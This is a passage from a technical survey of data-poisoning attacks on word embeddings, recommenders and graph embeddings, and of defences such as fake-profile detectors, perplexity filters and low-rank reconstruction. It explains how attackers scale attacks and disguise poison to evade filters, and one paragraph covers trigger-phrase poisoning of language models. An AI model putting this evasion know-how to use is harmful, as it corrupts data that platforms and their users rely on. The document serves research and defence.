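Published densities for text matrices differ widely. Schuster and colleagues found a density of about 1% for the 50,000 most common words in Wikipedia, while Pennington and colleagues report that 75% to 95% of entries are zero, which implies a density of 5% to 25%.

The higher density figures can't apply to a large vocabulary. One corpus in the GloVe paper has 1.6 billion words. With a window of ten words on either side, it contains about 16 billion pairs of nearby words, which could fill at most 32 billion cells, or 20% of the matrix for a 400,000-word vocabulary. That maximum assumes no pair occurs twice, but common pairs recur constantly, so the true density must be far lower. A density of 25% is plausible only for a smaller vocabulary or a much longer text.

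The table applies the 1% density to the whole Wikipedia matrix. Rarer words probably have emptier rows, so the true number of filled cells could be lower. At a density of 5%, there would be 8 billion filled cells.

Pennington and colleagues also worked out how the number of filled cells grows with the length of the text. In their corpora, the r-th most frequent pair of words has a count of about

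k / r^1.25

where k grows in proportion to the length of the text. The count falls to 1 when r reaches k^0.8, so the number of pairs that occur at all grows as the 0.8th power of the length. Ten times as much text fills about 6.3 times as many cells.

The density also rises by a factor of 6.3 if the vocabulary stays the same, but it falls by more than a third if the vocabulary roughly triples, because the matrix then has ten times as many cells. A text matrix can therefore become denser or sparser as the corpus grows, depending on how many rare words the embedding includes.

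### Walks fill in the graph

Cora's density of 0.2% covers only direct links, but DeepWalk factorises a matrix based on random walks, which also connects papers that have no direct link. If every paper had six links, which is close to Cora's average, each would have six direct neighbours and up to 30 more papers two steps away.

Bojchevski and Günnemann ran DeepWalk with a window of five steps and five random context nodes per real pair. With these settings, a pair's entry is above the floor if its walk probabilities for one to five steps add up to more than about 0.9%. A two-step path through papers with six links has a probability of 1/36, or 2.8%, which is enough to put the entry above the floor. Each row would then have up to 36 filled cells instead of six, for a density of about 1.3%.

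The floor also limits how many cells can be filled. A cell is filled only if walks visit node j more than k times as often as expected by chance, where k is the number of random context nodes and the visits expected by chance are proportional to a node's degree. Because the visit probabilities in a row sum to 1, the nodes with filled cells in that row can have at most 1/k of the total degree. With k = 5, at most about a fifth of a row's cells could be filled if those nodes had average degrees.

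### Running the earlier attacks on 400,000 words

Schuster and colleagues rejected earlier gradient attacks, which retrain the model at every step, and Bojchevski and Günnemann's attack on graphs because both would need too much computation for text.

Counting and training took Schuster's team four hours, which allows a rough test of the claim about gradient attacks. Repeating this work for 100 gradient steps would take 400 hours, or about 17 days, for a single pair of words. The benchmark of 100 pairs would take more than four and a half years, whereas the team's search takes 3.5 minutes per pair after the initial training.

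Retraining therefore takes too long for a large experiment on one computer, but a patient attacker could still target a single word. An attacker who used a random tenth of the corpus might finish in about two days. Zero gradients below the floor are the bigger obstacle, and faster hardware wouldn't change them.

For the graph attack, the table compares Cora with a 400,000-word matrix at a density of 1%.

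| | Cora | 400,000 words | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nodes or words | 2,810 | 400,000 | 142 |
| Possible pairs | 3.9 million | 80 billion | 20,000 |
| Memory for a dense matrix, at 4 bytes per cell | 32 MB | 640 GB | 20,000 |
| Filled cells | 15,962 | 1.6 billion | 100,000 |
| Targeted attack: inverse matrices, growing as V^2.373 | a few minutes | about nine months | 130,000 |
| General attack: eigenvectors, growing as V · E | a few seconds | more than a year | 14 million |

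V is the number of nodes or words, and E is the number of links or co-occurring pairs. The long running times assume three minutes and three seconds on Cora and the same hardware for both matrices.

The nine-month estimate is too low because the exponent 2.373 comes from theoretical algorithms that nobody uses in practice. Ordinary software inverts a matrix in time proportional to V³, so the ratio would be 2.9 million and three minutes would become about 16 years.

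On sparse graphs, the general attack's running time grows more slowly with matrix size than the targeted attack's. If the larger matrix had as few links per row as Cora, computing its eigenvectors would take 20,000 times as long as computing Cora's. But at 1% density, a word's row has about 4,000 filled cells, 700 times as many as a paper's row in Cora, so the computation would take 14 million times as long.

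### What sparse methods would save

An attacker could adapt the original calculations to store only the filled cells. At 8 bytes per cell for a value and a position, this takes about 13 GB, compared with 640 GB for the dense matrix. Even the dense matrix would fit on a large rented server, so memory is no longer much of a barrier.

The targeted attack calculates a full inverse matrix for each entry in the vectors, but predicting where one word will move requires only that word's row of each inverse. An iterative solver can find each row by solving a single system of linear equations, which it does by repeatedly multiplying the sparse matrix by a vector.

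With 100 entries per vector and 1,000 such steps for each, this would take about 160 trillion multiplications. That is 16 times the earlier estimate for a gradient attack on MovieLens, and a modern graphics card could probably do it in hours. But the solver might need many more steps because these matrices are nearly singular, which slows convergence.

The general attack has a similar shortcut. Its loss is the sum of the squares of all the singular values that a short vector discards, so the published method computes every eigenvalue. But the squares of all a matrix's singular values add up to the same total as the squares of its cells. An attacker could compute that total in one pass over the filled cells, then subtract the squares of the 100 largest singular values. This is easier for text, because the co-occurrences within the window are already counted and the attacker doesn't have to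 work out the effect of longer walks.

The choice of candidate pairs would still matter. Bojchevski and Günnemann sampled half a per cent of the pairs on Cora. The same share for text would be 400 million pairs, and a smaller sample could easily miss the few contexts that matter for a particular word.

The published graph attack therefore does need too much computation to run on text, as claimed, but these estimates suggest that a sparse version could run. It is less certain that this version would work, because the published method leaves out the logarithm in DeepWalk's matrix. Leaving it out did little harm on Cora, where no entry can exceed about 3,200 before the logarithm is taken.

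Entries for text can be far larger. Suppose two rare words each have a row mass of 500 and co-occur 50 times in a corpus whose counts total 20 billion. With k = 5, their entry before taking the logarithm is 800,000, while an ordinary pair's might be 2. The logarithm reduces these to 13.6 and 0.7, but without it a few rare pairs would dominate the loss. An attacker would therefore have to redesign the method for text as well as speed it up.

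Schuster's team use sparsity in a simpler way. When the attacker only wants to bring two words closer together, raising the source word's count with a context that neither word occurs with can't help, so the search drops all such contexts at the start. If each word has 4,000 filled cells, at most about 8,000 of the 400,000 contexts remain. With 30 step sizes, the search then has at most about 240,000 candidate changes per iteration instead of 12 million.

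### Success rates with different meanings

The amount of data an attacker must inject is harder to compare than the computation required, because each experiment defines success differently. On Yelp, Fang's team promoted a product into 22.6% of users' top ten lists. In the main GloVe test, Schuster and colleagues moved 72 of 100 source words into the top ten neighbours of their targets. The first figure is the share of users an attack reached, and the second is the share of attacks that succeeded. A product that reached one user in ten would score 10% on the first measure, but on the second it would count as either a success or a failure, depending on the threshold.

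The baseline success rate also differs between datasets. A random item has about a 0.04% chance of entering a list of ten from Yelp's 25,229 items, and a random word has about a 0.0025% chance of being among a given word's ten nearest neighbours in the 400,000-word Wikipedia vocabulary. On Cora, Bojchevski and Günnemann found 33.64% of nodes misclassified after random flips. A 30% success rate would therefore be far above chance on Yelp or Wikipedia, but below the result of random flips on Cora.

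Even within one paper, an attack with a higher success rate doesn't always move the vectors further. The table, whose figures all come from Schuster and colleagues, shows how much the attacks raised the cosine similarity between source and target words. Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way.

| Victim's embedding | Sequences allowed | Average rise in similarity | Pairs in the top ten, out of 100 |
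|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, 100 entries per vector | 1,250 | 0.64 | 72 |
| GloVe, 300 entries per vector | 1,250 | 0.60 | 87 |
| word2vec, skip-gram | 1,250 | 0.50 | 35 |
| word2vec, skip-gram | 2,500 | 0.56 | 49 |
| word2vec, predicting from context | 2,500 | 0.55 | 35 |

The attack moved words slightly less in the 300-entry GloVe vectors but got more of them into the top ten. Words are probably further apart in longer vectors, so a target's existing neighbours are less similar to it and easier to overtake. With 2,500 sequences, the two versions of word2vec also had nearly the same rise in similarity, but their success rates were 49% and 35%.

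A fairer comparison would use the number of records an attacker must add to move a vector a given distance. The papers rarely report this number, but their formulas suggest what it depends on.

### The row-mass hypothesis

Li and colleagues derived a formula for films that Sun and colleagues adapted to nodes. In this formula, each filled cell in a row makes the row's vector harder to move, and the total size of the matrix isn't a term.

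If vectors have one entry, every user's vector is 1 and there is no penalty, a film's vector is the average of its ratings. Suppose that a film has n honest ratings, and an attacker wants to move its vector a fraction f of the way from the honest average to the fake rating. The number of fake ratings needed is

n · f / (1 − f)

To move an item's vector halfway to the target, an attacker needs as many fake ratings as the item has honest ones, which is 20 for an average item in Fang's Yelp data and 740 for an average film on MovieLens. Adding users who never rate the item would not change this number.

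This suggests the hypothesis that the injection cost of a targeted attack depends more on the row mass of the item, node or word the attacker wants to move than on the size of the dataset. In an attack on text, the row that matters is mainly the source word's, because the source moves towards the target. The earlier "violin" example follows this pattern, with two added co-occurrences needed for a rare word and 51 for a common one.

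### Evidence that fits

The attack on company names in tweets provides the clearest support. Schuster and colleagues set its budget according to how often each name already appeared. The table shows how the entity-recognition program labelled the names after the attack.

| Added sequences, as a share of the name's appearances | Labelled as companies | Labelled as places |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 4 |
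| 2.5% | 12 | 4 |
| 25% | 10 | 10 |
| 50% | 6 | 19 |

A cap of 2,500 or 5,000 sequences lowered these shares for the most common names. The smallest budget didn't change the totals, but a budget of a quarter of each name's frequency more than doubled the number labelled as places, as the hypothesis predicts. The experiment can't show how many more sequences a common name needs than a rare one, because the two weren't given the same number.

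Attacks on made-up words, which start with a row mass of zero, also needed less text. Against GloVe, they used 211 or 661 sequences on average, compared with the 1,250 allowed for common words. The attacks on common words used their whole budget, but some might have succeeded with less, so the difference in text needed may be smaller than these figures suggest.

In another test, Schuster's team trained the victim's embedding on a mixture of Wikipedia and Common Crawl about a fifth as large as the full Wikipedia, and reduced the attack to 250 sequences. It got 68 of 100 words into the top ten, similar to its results with 1,250 sequences on the full corpus. But a smaller random sample contains fewer occurrences of every word, so the row masses shrank too. The result therefore fits equally well whether the number of sequences an attack needs depends on corpus size or on row mass.

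Recommenders and graphs provide clearer evidence about the effect of size. In Shams and Leith's study, group size didn't matter, but the number of people in the group who had rated the item did. When Geisler's team set attack budgets as a share of a node's links, nodes in the larger graph were no safer. However, those attacks targeted graph neural networks, which also use node features.

### Evidence against

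Some recommenders learn from blank cells, so the number of users matters even when a product's row is nearly empty. If a model gives each blank 1% of the weight of a click, the blanks for a product that nobody has clicked on weigh as much as 100 clicks on a site with 10,000 users, and as much as 10,000 clicks on a site with a million. An attacker has to outweigh these blanks. Row mass counts only filled cells, so it underestimates how well these models resist poisoning.

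This may partly explain why Xie's team, who attacked such a model, found obscure films harder to promote than popular ones. Row mass alone would suggest the opposite, because a vector with low row mass is easier to move. But popular films also start closer to the top 20, so a small movement is enough to get them in, while an obscure film's vector may have to move much further.

Row mass is still an imperfect measure of resistance in GloVe, even though GloVe ignores pairs that never co-occur, because a pair's training weight stops rising once its count reaches 100. A word with a few very frequent contexts could therefore be easier to move than a word with the same row mass spread over thousands of contexts.

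For DeepWalk, the number of filled cells in a node's row can differ greatly from its degree. A paper whose only link is to a widely cited survey has a degree of one, but walks from it reach many other papers within a few steps. Changing that link also redirects every walk that starts from the paper. The formula treats cells as separate, but an attacker can only change links, each of which affects many cells.

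Sun and colleagues tested an indirect attack, which couldn't change any links of the two nodes it targeted. It still raised the nodes' similarity by adding a few links between one node's neighbours and the other's. The cost of such an attack must depend partly on the neighbours' rows.

The hypothesis also explains little about attacks on a whole embedding, since the links that Bojchevski and Günnemann ranked as most harmful on Cora involved nodes of every degree. Low-degree nodes were easier to misclassify in their targeted attack, but its budget favoured those nodes.

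### Language models as an analogy

Souly and colleagues found that the number of poisoned documents needed to attack a language model stayed nearly constant across training sets of 6 billion to 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They found the same pattern in fine-tuning, when a developer trains an existing model further on a smaller set of examples. A rare trigger phrase resembles a made-up word only by analogy. A language model learns to predict the next token and doesn't factorise a co-occurrence matrix, so the trigger has no row whose mass a researcher could measure. The attack also teaches the model a new response instead of moving an existing vector.

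### Separating row mass from size

The experiments so far can't separate the effects of row mass and dataset size on the cost of an attack, because the two usually change together. A direct test would use one corpus and source words that appear in it 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 times. For each word, researchers would find the smallest number of sequences that raises its similarity to a target by a fixed amount, such as 0.3.

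They would then double the corpus in two ways, once with text that mentions neither word and once with text that mentions both at the usual rate. If row mass determines how many sequences the attack needs, that number should stay about the same in the first case and double in the second. For word2vec it might fall in the first case, as in the "violin" example.

The same design would work for products and nodes. For a recommender, the extra users would rate everything except the target product, and researchers would test one model that ignores missing ratings and one that learns from them. For a graph, researchers would add a new community far from the target node and compare the effect with that of adding links to the node itself.

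## Filters that remove implausible profiles, edges and sentences

Before training starts, anyone who trains a model on public data can delete records that look unnatural. Wang and colleagues treat this as one of two ways to defend a recommender, along with changing how the model learns. A filter needs a description of normal data and a limit on how far a record may depart from it. A stricter limit removes more poisoned records, but also more legitimate ones.

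Losing honest data matters because it dilutes the poison. If a filter removes a share D of the poison and a share F of the honest data, the amount of poison per honest record is multiplied by

(1 − D) / (1 − F)

A filter that removes 80% of the poison and 20% of the honest data cuts the ratio of poison to honest data to a quarter of its original value. A filter that removes half of each leaves the ratio unchanged and gives the model less data to learn from. If a filter removes a larger share of the honest data than of the poison, it raises the ratio and helps the attacker.

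### Users who share nobody's tastes

One early detector of fake users, by Mehta and Nejdl, looks for people whose ratings have little in common with anyone else's. Researchers call it PCA-VarSelect, after principal component analysis, a method for finding the strongest patterns in a table. It works as follows:

1. Rescale each user's ratings to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so that generous and harsh raters are comparable.
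2. Calculate the covariance of every pair of users, which is high if they like and dislike the same items.
3. Find the principal components of the resulting table. These are the patterns that account for most of what users have in common, and each user has a loading that measures how strongly they follow each pattern.
4. Add up the squares of each user's loadings on the first few components, and flag the users with the lowest totals.

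Suppose three real users each have a covariance of 0.5 with one another, and a fake user who rates films at random has a covariance of 0.1 with each of them. On the first component, the squared loadings are 0.32 for each real user and 0.03 for the fake user, so the fake user stands out. If the fake user also had a covariance of 0.5 with each real user, all four would have squared loadings of 0.25 and the method couldn't tell them apart.

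The method needs no examples of fake users, so a site that has never caught any can still use it. But the defender has to decide how many accounts to flag, and real people with few ratings or unusual tastes also get low scores.

*SemanticShield* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) compared this method with newer ones on MovieLens-1M, clicks from a news site (MIND) and Amazon clothing reviews. Two of the six attacks tested use simple fake profiles. Random profiles contain arbitrary items, while bandwagon profiles, as Cheng and colleagues describe them, mix popular items with ordinary ones. The other four attacks use deep learning to design the profiles. In the table, CBS is a detector that traces suspicious behaviour from one account to others, and the last column gives the share of real users that each detector wrongly flagged, averaged over the six attacks.

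| Data | Detector | Random profiles caught | Bandwagon profiles caught | Learned profiles caught, average | Real users flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens-1M | PCA-VarSelect | 53% | 75% | 0% | 16.8% |
| MovieLens-1M | CBS | 93% | 95% | 95% | 1.6% |
| MovieLens-1M | SemanticShield | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0.07% |
| MIND | PCA-VarSelect | 97% | 0% | 27% | 44.2% |
| MIND | CBS | 93% | 82% | 86% | 1.7% |
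| MIND | SemanticShield | 100% | 100% | 99% | 0.24% |
| Clothing | PCA-VarSelect | 78% | 0% | 20% | 31.7% |
| Clothing | CBS | 95% | 80% | 72% | 1.8% |
| Clothing | SemanticShield | 100% | 98% | 100% | 0.51% |

On MovieLens-1M, the PCA-VarSelect filter caught 32 of the 60 fake users with random profiles and flagged about 970 real users. It caught none of the fake users from the learned attacks but still flagged 17% of the real users. If those real users had an average number of ratings, deleting them would have increased the fake users' weight relative to the honest data by about a fifth, leaving the site more vulnerable than it would have been without the filter.

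The method's detection rate also varied widely between attacks. On the news data, it caught every fake user created by one learned attack, PoisonRec, but at most 5% of those created by each of the other three. A defender who tested it only against PoisonRec would have overestimated how well it detects fake users.

### Reading the titles

PCA-VarSelect uses only users' item ratings, while SemanticShield also uses the items' titles and descriptions. SemanticShield's first stage flags two groups of users with little computation: those whose histories closely resemble another user's, and those who have interacted with an unusually large share of unpopular items. In the second stage, a language model judges whether a real person could have produced each flagged user's list of items.

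Li, Zhou and colleagues first gave this task to the general-purpose model Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which has 70 billion parameters. Without task-specific training, it caught 86% to 93% of fake users on average and flagged 0.7% to 2.3% of real ones. They then trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters, rewarding correct classifications and penalising missed fake users more heavily than false alarms. This smaller model produced the SemanticShield results in the table.

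The detector was trained on data from the same six attacks it was later tested on. It also caught 97% to 100% of the fake users from two attacks that were not in its training data. But none of these attacks was designed to evade a detector that uses titles. Attackers choose items for their effect on the vectors, and an attacker who knew about the filter could also choose items that make sense together.

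The experiments don't show how much the filter reduced the promotion of the target items. Li, Zhou and colleagues measured how well the system recommended items that people had really chosen, and the attacks hardly affected this. On MovieLens-1M, HR@50 was 34.7% before the attack, 34.3% after it and 34.5% with the filter.

When an attack is small, even a filter with a low false-alarm rate can flag more real users than fake ones. SemanticShield flagged 0.24% of real users on the news data, which would be 2,400 people on a site with a million users. Suppose the filter also caught every fake account. If the attacker had 10,000 accounts, about four in five of the flagged accounts would be fake. If the attacker had only 500, or 0.05% of users, about five in six would belong to real people.

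A high detection rate against one set of attacks is also weak evidence that a detector will catch others. *AlignPoison* (2026) attacks generative recommenders, which produce the next recommendation piece by piece, as a language model produces text. It tested its fake users against Fraudulent Action Propagation, which appears to be the same method as CBS. With the threshold set to flag 1% of real users, the detector caught between 0% and 1.2% of the fake ones, about as many as flagging 1% of accounts at random would catch.

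### Copies of real users

The easiest way to make a fake account look real is to copy a real user's history. In *Auditing Representation-Space Fraud Detection*, Swarup, Shrivastava and Thakur (2026) tested detectors on fake users who duplicate a real person's whole history and add one to three target items. The detectors examined the vectors that the graph-based recommender LightGCN had learned for each account.

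The detectors had an AUC of 0.94 to 1.00 against invented profiles, including some from a neural network trained to imitate real ones. Their AUC against copied profiles, on a sample of MovieLens-1M users, was 0.48 to 0.51, no better than chance. Their estimated probabilities did not reveal this failure, as they were off by an average of 37 percentage points for the copies, compared with less than 1 point for the easiest attack.

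Swarup and colleagues prove that no detector that relies on the vectors can do better than chance if a fake profile and a real one differ only in ways the vectors ignore. LightGCN uses only which items people rated, not how many stars they gave. Its averaging over the graph then brings a copied profile even closer to the original. The mean distance between them is 1.98, compared with 3.09 when the same vectors are used without averaging, which amounts to plain matrix factorisation.

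Plain matrix factorisation doesn't reliably solve the problem, however. On MovieLens-1M, the copies were easier to detect with its vectors than with LightGCN's, but on a set of DVD reviews they were harder to detect. The copies hampered the detectors less on Amazon reviews of musical instruments than on MovieLens-1M, and least on the DVD reviews.

A much simpler check still worked. For each profile, Swarup and colleagues found the most similar other profile, measured by Jaccard similarity:

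items in both profiles / items in either profile

If a real user has rated 100 films and a fake one copies all of them and adds three, their similarity is 100/103, or 0.97. Few pairs of real users overlap this much. Checking for this overlap reached an AUC of 0.92 to 0.97 on the same copies that had evaded the detectors on MovieLens-1M.

But its average precision was only 0.50 to 0.57, so roughly half of the accounts near the top of the list of suspects were real. This is probably largely because a copied profile and its original are each other's closest match and so get the same score. A site that deleted both would lose one real customer for every fake one. It could instead look at the few items that differ between the two profiles. If many pairs of near-identical accounts differ by the same product, the accounts that include it are probably fake.

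These results concern detection, and it isn't clear how well such copied profiles promote a product. An attacker who copies whole profiles can still choose which users to copy, but has little choice over the other items in each profile. The choice of other items made a large difference in the experiments on optimised attacks.

### Links between dissimilar nodes

A filter can examine the dozens of ratings in a fake profile, but an added link is a single 1 in the adjacency matrix, so the filter has to judge the link by the two nodes it connects.

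Wu and colleagues noticed that attacks on graph neural networks tended to link nodes with dissimilar features, so in *Adversarial Examples on Graph Data* (2019) they proposed deleting links between nodes that have too little in common. In a citation network, a paper's features can be the words it contains, and the filter can use the same Jaccard similarity as the check for copied users. Two papers that each have 40 distinct words and share 20 of them have a similarity of 20/60, or 0.33. If they share no words, the similarity is 0 and the filter deletes the link. Wu and colleagues reported that the filter made targeted attacks on graph convolutional networks less successful.

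The filter relies on linked nodes resembling each other. This is reasonable for citation networks, since papers mostly cite others on the same subject, but not for a network of buyers and sellers. Even in a citation network, a genuine link between papers in different fields looks much like a planted one.

In the coauthor network that Sun and colleagues attacked, nearly all of the most important links the attack added were between the two fields, but few of the original links were. Deleting every link between the fields would have removed almost all of those additions and few honest links. But it would also have removed all evidence of collaboration between the fields, which may be what someone studying the network wants to know about.

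Bojchevski and Günnemann work with plain graphs, in which nodes have no features, so this filter has nothing to compare. If features are available, a defender can use the filter even when the embedding method ignores them. For example, the papers in Cora contain words, so a defender who has those words could filter the links first and then run DeepWalk on the rest. A defender could not do this for a network of anonymous accounts, because the accounts have no features to compare.

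Without node features, the defender has to use the graph's structure to find suspicious links. The links that Bojchevski and Günnemann's attack ranked highest on Cora didn't stand out by degree or centrality. Since they were compared with the graph's remaining links, they were probably existing links that the attack would remove. If so, a defender can't easily predict which genuine links an attacker will delete, but the result is weaker evidence about whether added links would stand out.

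Instead of using features, a filter could require two linked nodes to share at least one neighbour. In the earlier example of two clubs, this filter would delete all ten honest links between the clubs even without an attack, because partners from different clubs have no acquaintances in common. But if an attacker linked Ann to a second person in the other club, the filter would keep that link, because the two already share two acquaintances, Ann's partner and that person's partner. The filter could also delete many honest links on Citeseer, where the average paper has only 3.5 links and many linked papers probably share no neighbours.

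These filters cannot undo an attack that deletes links from a graph. The remaining links are all genuine, so a filter that removes some of them adds to the damage. A defender would need to predict which links are missing and restore them, or keep older copies of the graph for comparison.

### Word counts and unlikely sentences

For text, Schuster and colleagues first considered monitoring word frequencies. A sudden rise in a word's frequency could reveal an attack, but a made-up word isn't suspicious in itself, because new words constantly appear on social media. Their example is "covfefe", which spread across Twitter within hours.

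The frequencies of established words are more stable, but the attack barely changes most of them. The planted text increased a target word's count by at most 13% in the résumé experiment and at most 3% in the translation experiment. Most other words gained only a few occurrences.

The source word is easier to detect if it already exists. A monitor might have detected the increased frequency of some of the rarer source words in the Wikipedia benchmark, although news events can also double a word's frequency.

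Their second filter used a language model to look for implausible sentences. Perplexity measures how badly the model predicts the words of a sentence. If the model gives every word a probability of 1/50, the perplexity is 50. A string of unrelated words has a high perplexity, so a filter can delete every sentence whose perplexity exceeds a chosen limit.

Schuster and colleagues used GPT-2, a language model from 2019, to filter implausible sentences from Twitter text. The filter removed 80% of the attack sequences and 20% of the real corpus. This would cut the ratio of planted to honest text to a quarter of its original value, so the attacker would need about four times as many sequences to restore it.

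The attacker then built sequences from phrases that already occurred in the corpus, and these sequences scored as much more plausible under the model. In a test on two million tweets with skip-gram vectors, the attacker tried to make an invented word the nearest neighbour of each of 20 target words. The filter discarded every sentence with a perplexity above the median.

| | Ordinary attack sequences | Sequences built from existing phrases |
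|---|---|---|
| Average size of the attack, in sequences | 41 | 81 |
| Similarity of the two words, no filter | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Similarity after discarding half the corpus | 0.21 | 0.63 |
| Median rank, no filter | 1 | 1 |
| Median rank after discarding half the corpus | no vector | 2 |
| Share of the corpus lost when the filter removes 80% of the attack | 20% | 70% |

The strict filter stopped most of the ordinary attacks. More than half of the made-up words appeared fewer than five times in the remaining text, so the program didn't give them a vector. But the sequences built from existing phrases kept a median rank of 2.

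The defender would have to discard 70% of the real tweets to remove 80% of those sequences, and the ratio of planted to real text would fall by only a third. Two other disguises were less successful, with median ranks of 56 and 670 after the strict filter.

The disguise increased the attack from 41 to 81 sequences, which is still very little text. Established words might be better protected, because the sequences that pass the filter would have to outweigh those words' genuine contexts. Twitter is also a difficult corpus for this defence because many real tweets are ungrammatical. An encyclopedia's sentences are more regular, so a filter could probably be stricter there without removing as many real sentences.

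### Newer language models as filters

GPT-2 is seven years old, and current models predict text far better. A newer model would probably discard fewer real tweets, because it would assign higher probabilities than GPT-2 does to their slang, abbreviations and names. It should therefore do better against ordinary attack sequences than 80% detection with 20% false alarms.

It is less clear how much a newer model would help against sequences built from real phrases. GPT-2 can score each phrase as normal without detecting that the phrases don't belong together. A better model might detect this, especially if a defender prompted it to judge whether the whole passage made sense instead of using perplexity alone. The fake-user experiments give some support for this, because Llama-3-70B-Instruct identified most fake profiles from lists of titles alone.

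But the attacker can use newer models too. Schuster's team had to assemble their sequences from existing phrases, whereas a current model can write fluent sentences about almost any combination of words. Fluent sentences include words needed only for grammar, so the attacker would probably need more of them than of the bare sequences. Each sentence would be difficult to distinguish from ordinary text, because only its purpose would be different.

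Schuster and colleagues also object that language models learn from public text, so an attacker could poison the filter too. Calculating perplexity for every sentence took a lot of computation, so they tested the filter on two million tweets rather than their full set of about 45 million. A large modern model needs much more computation per sentence than GPT-2, although a lightweight first stage like SemanticShield's could reduce the number of sentences it has to process.

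### Using a filter on other kinds of data

Monitoring row mass is the easiest check to transfer, because films, nodes and words all have rows with totals. It detects some attacks more easily than others. In Fang and colleagues' Yelp experiment, 58 fake accounts raised an average product from 20 ratings to 78, far more than the 13% increase in a word's count. Bojchevski and Günnemann's targeted attack could more than double the links of a node that had only one or two. Products and social media accounts can also become popular suddenly, so the monitor would flag genuine rises in popularity along with attacks.

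Checking for near-copies could also work on text, but the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of records. The 6,040 users of MovieLens-1M form about 18 million pairs, and 45 million tweets form about 1 quadrillion, so a defender would need a method that compares only likely matches. For graphs, the check would be unreliable, since two papers with three citations each can easily cite the same three works.

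Other filters need a new description of normal data for each use. PCA-VarSelect assumes that people share tastes, Wu's filter assumes that linked nodes share features, and a perplexity filter relies on a model of the language. A language model therefore can't score a link in a plain graph, nor can a filter for ratings judge a sentence. The description can differ even between two recommenders, since SemanticShield's prompt includes background on how real users of the particular site behave.

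Attackers can imitate normal data of every kind, but doing so usually weakens the attack or requires more fake data. In the 2016 attack on MovieLens, the fake users who passed a t-test were slightly less effective than those designed without regard to detection. Mao and colleagues made their fake profiles harder to detect by putting the target and trigger items together in fewer of them, which cut the hit rate by almost half. With only five fake accounts, they found no consistent trade-off between detectability and hit rate, partly because the share of profiles containing both items could take only a few values. Schuster's team needed twice as many sequences to make theirs look normal, but the attack lost little of its effect.

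A filter is more useful if it is hard to evade. Detection rates against existing attacks don't measure this, because those attackers weren't trying to evade the filter. A better test would let the attacker adapt to each filter, then measure how many more accounts, links or sentences the attacker needs to achieve the same effect and how much genuine data the filter removes.

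## Low-rank, robust and certified learning as defences

Wang and colleagues describe two kinds of defence. Filters delete suspicious records before training, while the other kind keeps the data and changes the model so that the same poison does less harm. The second kind is useful when fake records look like real ones, because the defender doesn't have to recognise each fake.

### Rebuilding a graph from its strongest patterns

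Nettack is a targeted attack on graph convolutional networks. It changes a few links and features of one node so that the network misclassifies it, and avoids changes that would noticeably alter the graph's degree distribution. *All You Need Is Low (Rank)* (Entezari, Al-Sayouri and colleagues, 2020) compared the singular values of the adjacency matrix before and after Nettack. The attack hardly changed the large values, and most of the differences were among the small ones. *Efficient Low-Rank GNN Defense Against Structural Attacks* (2023) describes the same pattern for Metattack, which targets the whole graph.

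Entezari's team therefore discard the small singular values:

1. Split the adjacency matrix and the feature matrix into patterns, ordered by singular value.
2. Add up the ten strongest patterns of each matrix to get an approximate copy.
3. Train the network on the approximate copies.

In the earlier example of two clubs with ten members each, the two largest singular values are 10 and 8, and the rest are at most 2. Reconstructing the matrix from only the two strongest patterns gives every pair in the same club a value of 0.9 and every pair from different clubs a value of 0.1. If an attacker links Ann to a second person in the other club, the reconstruction reduces that link from 1 to about 0.27. However, it also reduces the genuine links between partners from 1 to 0.1 when there is no attack.

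Entezari and colleagues justify the method by comparing the size of the attack with the size of the patterns that the reconstruction keeps. If an attacker changes n links of one node, the largest singular value of those changes is √n. Nettack can make two more changes than the node has links, so it can make nine changes to a node with seven links, and their largest singular value is 3. If the graph's tenth singular value is larger than 3, a reconstruction from ten patterns should discard the attack. By this reasoning, ten patterns should protect more than 99% of the nodes in each of the three test graphs.

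The table shows the share of 40 target nodes that each model classified correctly. t-PINE is a node embedding method that factorises the links together with a table of which nodes have similar features, here into vectors of 32 entries. LowBlow is an attack that Entezari's team designed against their own defence.

| Graph | Model | No attack | Nettack | LowBlow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citeseer | Graph convolutional network | 83% | 2% | 5% |
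| Citeseer | The same, with ten patterns | 80% | 64% | 31% |
| Citeseer | t-PINE | 74% | 72% | 55% |
| Cora | Graph convolutional network | 82% | 1% | 6% |
| Cora | The same, with ten patterns | 76% | 59% | 35% |
| Cora | t-PINE | 68% | 64% | 48% |
| PolBlogs | Graph convolutional network | 90% | 6% or 9% | 6% |
| PolBlogs | The same, with ten patterns | 84% | 62% | 38% |
| PolBlogs | t-PINE | 87% | 30% | 33% |

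(The paper gives two values for the undefended network under Nettack on PolBlogs.)

The reconstruction undid most of Nettack's damage, but it lowered accuracy by 3 to 6 percentage points when there was no attack. Nettack still lowered the defended network's score by 16 to 22 points, so the argument about singular values overstates the protection. That argument also doesn't cover Nettack's changes to the nodes' features. It depends on the attack forming a separate pattern, but a planted link that fits one of the graph's strong patterns becomes part of that pattern.

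### Attacks that survive the reconstruction

LowBlow exploits this weakness. It takes the matrix of changes that Nettack made, replaces some of its strongest patterns with the strongest patterns of the original graph, and adds the result to the graph. The reconstruction keeps much of the attack. Under LowBlow, the defended network classified only 31% to 38% of targets correctly. *GARNET* (2022) found that other low-rank defences did worse under LowBlow on Cora than a network with no defence.

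Entezari and colleagues argue that LowBlow is noticeable because the degree distribution after the attack failed a statistical test. However, their threshold would reject 95% of pairs of samples from the same distribution, so failing the test is weak evidence. A better objection is that LowBlow produces fractional values throughout the matrix, and an attacker cannot add a fraction of a link to a real graph.

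In *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?*, Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues broke the defence by changing whole links. Gradients through the reconstruction are unstable, so an attacker can't easily follow them. The team instead used a simpler calculation, which reconstructs the clean graph once and weights each possible change by how well it fits the graph's strong patterns. Changes with a high weight should survive the reconstruction. The attack often added links to high-degree nodes, probably because the strong patterns of these graphs are concentrated on a few nodes.

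On Cora, changing 2% of the links, or about 160, pushed the defended network's accuracy below 24%. In the earlier tests by Geisler's team, an undefended network on the same graph still had 64.5% accuracy after an attack with a 10% budget. The attacks and settings differ, but the reconstruction seems to have made the network much easier to attack.

Entezari's team also claim that any attack that preserves the degree distribution must alter mainly the small singular values. The attack by Mujkanovic's team doesn't refute this, because its only limit was the number of changed links. But a defender who relies on the claim also has to check that the degree distribution hasn't changed, which requires a clean graph for comparison.

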